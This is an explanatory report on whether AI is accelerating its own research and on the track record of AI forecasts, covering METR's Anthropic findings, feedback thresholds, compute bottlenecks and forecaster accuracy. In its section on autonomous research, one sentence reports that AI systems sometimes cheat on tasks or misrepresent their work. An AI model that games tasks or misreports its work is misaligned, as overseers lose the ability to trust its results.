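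Other companies may have gained less. Chan and colleagues say Google has reported using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its coding, technical design and generation of research ideas. But wide use does not guarantee a large speed-up. One guess, in *My picture of the present in AI*, is that Google DeepMind's speed-up is much smaller because its models are worse at coding and research, though it could be larger if most of its staff use Anthropic's models.

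### Can AI do the research by itself?

METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from people using AI as an assistant. A runaway loop would need AI to do much more of the research on its own, and tests of that ability have given mixed results.

AI does fairly well at deciding what to do next in a project already under way. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on such decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. However, choosing the next step is a narrower skill than choosing a project's goal.

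AI systems find whole research projects harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

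An automated pipeline has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference, and one accepted paper doesn't show how often such a system would succeed.

METR has also compared AI and human researchers by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an AI agent achieves more improvement for the money than a person, and above which it achieves less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimates that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

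Each model started from a version that was already fast and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort over the whole contest. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas usable, but dismissed most of them as adjustments to settings.

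This is a hard test, because people had already found the easy improvements. METR left out the models of summer 2026, which might do better. Anthropic says one of them, Claude Opus 5, wastes less effort on dead ends. The test also didn't cover people working with AI, which is how Anthropic has got most of its speed-up.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Naam argues that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself with growing autonomy but, short of a major conceptual breakthrough, with diminishing returns. Reliability is one obstacle. A fully autonomous system would have to complete many research tasks in sequence, and OpenAI's agents still fail some that would take a person a few minutes.

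Cunningham and colleagues make a similar calculation with a less pessimistic result. They assume that *r* is about 1, which means research effort must double each time algorithms become twice as efficient to keep progress from slowing. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15% to keep the loop going.

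They then compare this threshold with the gain so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% per point. This is below the threshold even if the engineers were right, and the engineers probably overestimated.

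The same formula shows how much depends on that one survey figure:

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7% | 9 times |
| 1.6 times | 3% | 5 times |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 17% | already strong enough |

Naam's range corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times, which was a reasonable estimate for early 2026. METR's findings suggest a slightly larger gain. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, it has made research about 1.7 times as fast, and the loop would need to be four to five times stronger. The last row shows why the polls at Anthropic would matter if they were reliable, although the company's newest model is more than 16 points ahead of 3.7 Sonnet, which raises the threshold.

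These figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest gains matter more. Moving from a model that completes lines of code to one that runs experiments probably helps researchers more per point than earlier improvements did. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Naam's estimate is therefore good evidence that a takeoff hasn't started, but weaker evidence that one won't start in 2027 or 2028.

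### Could higher spending explain the speed-up?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest rising spending as an alternative explanation for faster progress. METR is confident from its data that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But companies also spend money on staff, experiments and running AI agents, so rising spending could still explain the faster progress.

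Spending on agents has risen especially fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In that case, better AI and higher spending both contributed, since the models had become good enough for the company to spend far more on AI labour. But a share can't grow 100-fold again once it is above 1%. If much of the recent speed-up came from switching compute to agents, part of it will not recur.

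### Would experiments run out of compute?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose 1,000 people share 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. If a million AI researchers replaced those people, each would have a tenth of a chip. The AIs would have to gain far more from thinking and from very small experiments than people do now.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which they could not test. Chan and colleagues read the results as showing that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments do have to grow this way. Better algorithms would not help, because they would reduce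 the compute needed for an experiment of a given scale but raise the scale of the best models by the same factor. If small experiments remain informative, compute need not be a bottleneck.

Developers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large runs from small ones, which is a point in favour of small experiments. But Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company would be unlikely to use that much compute on experiments if its researchers could manage with far fewer.

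A large training run can last three months or more, but at ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take only about five weeks. To go that fast, developers would have to keep improving the same model after pretraining or learn to train new ones much faster.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times cheaper makes training about 1.8 times cheaper overall, and even making it free would only halve the cost. Progress would be very fast for a while, then stall until AI could improve the other step.

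### Do the best algorithms need ever more compute?

Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers who measure the design's benefit after years of growth in compute will credit it with the larger gain. In a software-only explosion, compute would barely grow, so new ideas would improve efficiency less than the historical record suggests, and *r* would be lower.

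Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. In another hypothetical example, a company triples its training compute in a year and finds that its new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. At the old scale, they would be only 2.5 times as efficient. Using the lower figure reduces *r* by about a quarter, enough to turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. But Davidson believes companies measure their algorithms every few months, so compute grows much less between measurements. With quarterly measurements, the correction is only about 7%, which lowers an *r* of 1.2 to 1.1.

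This answer works for companies' internal figures if Davidson is right about how companies measure them. It is less reassuring about published estimates of *r*, because many of them cover years when compute grew rapidly. The central estimates are so close to 1 that even a modest correction could move them to the other side of it.

### A one-time gain, a faster pace or a runaway?

AI could speed up its own development in three ways. It could give a single boost, after which progress would return to its old pace. It could raise the pace permanently. Or it could keep raising the pace, so that each year would bring more progress than the last. The table shows the yearly gain on the ECI in each case, assuming a gain of 15 points a year before AI started to help.

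| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Steady faster growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Runaway growth | 30 | 60 | 120 |

The first column is the same in every row, and Anthropic has had only about one year of faster progress. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is therefore not enough on its own to tell which of the three cases applies.

That evidence favours a lasting increase in the pace of progress at Anthropic, at least on tasks that are easy to check. Mowshowitz notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, but the unreleased models that followed continued the faster trend. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. METR studied only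 Anthropic, so its findings may not apply to other companies.

Nothing published so far shows runaway growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that a self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, so runaway growth would be hard to detect in its early stages. Anthropic's staff, chips and spending have all been growing, so its results can't show what AI would achieve without that growth.

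Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold also wrote a METR note with the same title, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and how fast their algorithms improve when compute is held constant.

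## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Most forecasters expect AI to keep improving for the rest of the decade, and few think a plateau is likely. Their estimates of when AI will match skilled professionals differ by more than twenty years. Expert panels have mostly underestimated what models could do, but products, especially driverless cars, have often arrived years later than predicted.

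### Who expects what?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the 277 experts who answered one early round. Fewer than half were computer scientists or worked in industry, and the rest were economists or think-tank staff.

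In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI. It defined AGI as a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

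The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so their medians for that milestone are around the end of 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

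The clearest probability for a plateau comes from *Preparing for the Age of AI*, by the German appliedAI Institute. In August 2026, it gave a 5% chance that AI would improve only marginally over the next 36 months, a 50% chance that progress would continue at its recent pace and a 45% chance that it would accelerate. None of these outcomes clearly covers progress at half the recent pace, so the 5% is the chance of a near-halt, and we can infer little from it about the chance of gradual slowing.

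The UK's Government Office for Science deliberately gave no probabilities for its June 2026 trajectories, just as the OECD had given none for its scenarios. In the three trajectories for 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most cognitive tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office does expect capability to keep rising, and even in its slowest trajectory progress slows but doesn't stop.

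Yoshua Bengio thinks a stall is possible but unlikely, and he also gives no probability. In January 2026 he called it "a minority scenario", according to *‘We could hit a wall’*. That could mean 5% or 40%, so neither a stall nor continued progress could prove him wrong. None of these forecasters gave a probability for a bust.

### Why do the dates differ by decades?

| Milestone | Main test | Forecast |
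|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company prefers it to the best human researchers working without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited price | 2050, if it arrives this century |

The second milestone, a superhuman researcher, demands more skill than the third, LEAP's AGI, yet its forecast date is more than twenty years earlier. Part of the reason is that a company could use a superhuman researcher in secret, whereas LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and good enough to convince most of the panel. It also has to succeed in every occupation, so one difficult profession could delay the date by years.

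The AI Futures Project also forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. LEAP's panelists had to allow for new laws, wars and financial crashes.

Neither definition includes manual work, but forecasts of AI's effect on society have to account for it. FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% that it would be comparable to agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. Those answers depend on robots, laboratories and building sites, whereas a superhuman AI researcher would need only computers. Someone could therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and a recognisable economy in 2040 without contradiction.

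These differences don't explain the whole gap, because LEAP's experts also expected slower progress on METR's tests. FRI asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks, so reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings. For that to take until mid-2030, each doubling would have to take around 21 months, three times METR's long-run average. Even under the OECD's slowing rule, models would reach eight hours in early 2028.

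### When were forecasts too slow?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which examined 38 questions whose answers had become known, found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

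Mathematics surprised LEAP's experts too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel answered in August and September 2025, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, the 60% forecast would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026. One such surprise does not prove that the panel was badly calibrated, but it is in the same direction as the benchmark errors.

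AI had nearly reached the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, three days before the survey deadline, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The forecast would have been right only if progress had nearly stopped for the rest of the year, but METR's later tests found continued rapid improvement.

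People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, more than double the best result at the time of the forecast. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours.

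METR's old tests can't show which of Cotra's guesses was better, because they became unreliable above 16 hours, the level Mythos reached in May. From there, task length would reach about 35 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, or about 60 hours if it doubled every four. Cotra's first median therefore looks too low, but the revised guess may be too high. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, which has not happened.

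One wrong input ruined an older, otherwise careful forecast by Cotra. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the assumed rate and 243 times as efficient at 200% a year.

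Few forecasters expected AI to speed up research at Anthropic as much as METR found in November. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Even with its most aggressive forecaster's assumptions, the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group infers from METR's findings. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the forecasts may be less wrong than they look.

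### Did the sceptics do better?

Predictions in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall were partly right about pretraining, which stalled for a while, but wrong about capability. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) made a milder forecast, that progress on METR's tests would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Progress hasn't clearly slowed yet, but the forecast runs through 2027.

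Gary Marcus's record is mixed. In spring 2025, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, he rejected a claim circulating online that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take a person over an hour. He was probably right, because OpenAI's agents were still failing most two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026. But he also argued that METR's graph rested on a flawed premise, and anyone who ignored the graph for that reason would have missed a real and rapid rise in AI's ability.

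Predictions about AI's own forecasting ability offer a clearer test of accuracy. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, FRI judged that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on FRI's own benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

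Cowen's guess looks much closer, although AI has not clearly caught up with the best people. In Wilson's comparison, the professionals and the bots tied as teams, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

### When were forecasts too fast?

In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none that year. Waymo's growth since 2020 shows that the technology could work, as the optimists expected, but it took longer than they predicted.

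*AI 2027* is easier to score because it made dated, numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
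| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | It reached about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the average depends on which measures they included. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% relied mostly on less relevant measures, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that by the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. That criticism was fair in February, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research.

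By August the group put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario's largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government also brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, that measure had been the furthest behind, though the estimates come from different methods.

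Naam found from OpenAI's internal records that real work has followed the scenario less closely. The scenario was also faster than some of its writers thought likely. It has a superhuman coder appearing in March 2027, but the median forecast of Eli Lifland, one of the writers, was 2030.

Some of the forecasts that proved too early came from people who were not takeoff enthusiasts. Respondents to a broader survey predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 88% at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judges the combined forecasts about right on benchmarks overall.

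In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, described how AI might develop up to 2026, and his forecast had errors in both directions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected did not happen.

### How does the plateau scenario compare with 2026?

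Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote the Centre for Future Generations' plateau scenario as one of five possible futures, so its errors don't count against them as forecasters. But its steps show what a plateau beginning in 2026 might have looked like:

| Step in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Coding agents become routine in software teams by mid-2026 | Right |
| The largest public models take well over 10²⁷ operations to train by mid-2026 | Probably too high, as the largest known run took about half of 10²⁷ |
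| A shortage of good data holds models back | Wrong so far, as pretraining losses fell steeply |
| Investment in large data centres dries up | Wrong, as the five biggest spenders roughly doubled their capital spending |
| Skills learned on checkable tasks carry over poorly, and general-purpose agents stay unreliable | Partly right |
| Capability flattens by late 2026 | Wrong so far |

The scenario was most accurate about the models' weaknesses, which still appear in Hong's tests of real work and in METR's evaluation-design task. These weaknesses help halt progress in the scenario, but actual models kept improving despite them, apparently with smaller training runs than those in the scenario.

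### Who gains from being believed?

Staff of AI companies and investors in them profit when others expect growth. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a claim that could also attract investors. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the company credit for naming a date but wished the prediction were more precise, and put the chance of it coming true at around 6%. Still, Anthropic's staff have information that outsiders lack, such as the results of unreleased models, so dismissing their forecasts altogether would be a mistake.

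Critics have reputations to protect as well. Someone known for predicting that AI progress will stall can describe each advance as narrow or each slow month as the start of the stall. The AI Futures Project has the opposite incentive. It is known for a scenario set in 2027 and campaigns for a slowdown, which seems more urgent if 2027 is the right date. To its credit, it publishes its forecasting errors and revises its forecasts in both directions.

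Panels have subtler biases. People who agree to answer regular questions about AI probably find it more important than most of their colleagues do. The wording of questions can also push answers towards faster progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises one question for offering only slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Panelists who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario could not say so.

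Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that an FRI blog post overstated superforecasters' confidence that AI would soon beat them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

Forecasters' incentives are a poor guide to who will be right. FRI's panel had no product to promote, but its median forecast for mathematics was still far too cautious.

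### How much weight should forecasts get?

Forecasts deserve less weight than the direct evidence, partly because they draw on it. For example, METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision, so counting both as evidence for a takeoff means counting much of the same evidence twice.

The most detailed forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch notes that he and Lifland had pushed their dates later during 2025 before bringing them forward again. It is sensible to revise a forecast in response to evidence, but revisions this large suggest that the dates are not accurate to within a year.

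Median forecasts also don't show how much forecasters disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median forecast for 2030 on a very hard programming benchmark was low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

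Recent trends have been a better guide to the next year's test results than panel medians. Forecasts are more useful where trends don't help, such as in judging whether a new law or an unforeseen technical obstacle will interrupt progress. If a reader concludes from the direct evidence that a plateau by 2029 has a 15% chance, giving the appliedAI Institute's 5% forecast a quarter of the weight would lower that to 12.5%. A small adjustment is appropriate because the institute doesn't have a long forecasting record.

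That record will build up slowly. If no plateau occurs by August 2029, that will favour someone who gave it a 5% chance over someone who gave it 20% by a ratio of only 0.95 to 0.80. If one does occur, it will favour the person who said 20% by four to one. Forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027 will be a much quicker test, because the people who made them thought they would probably come true.
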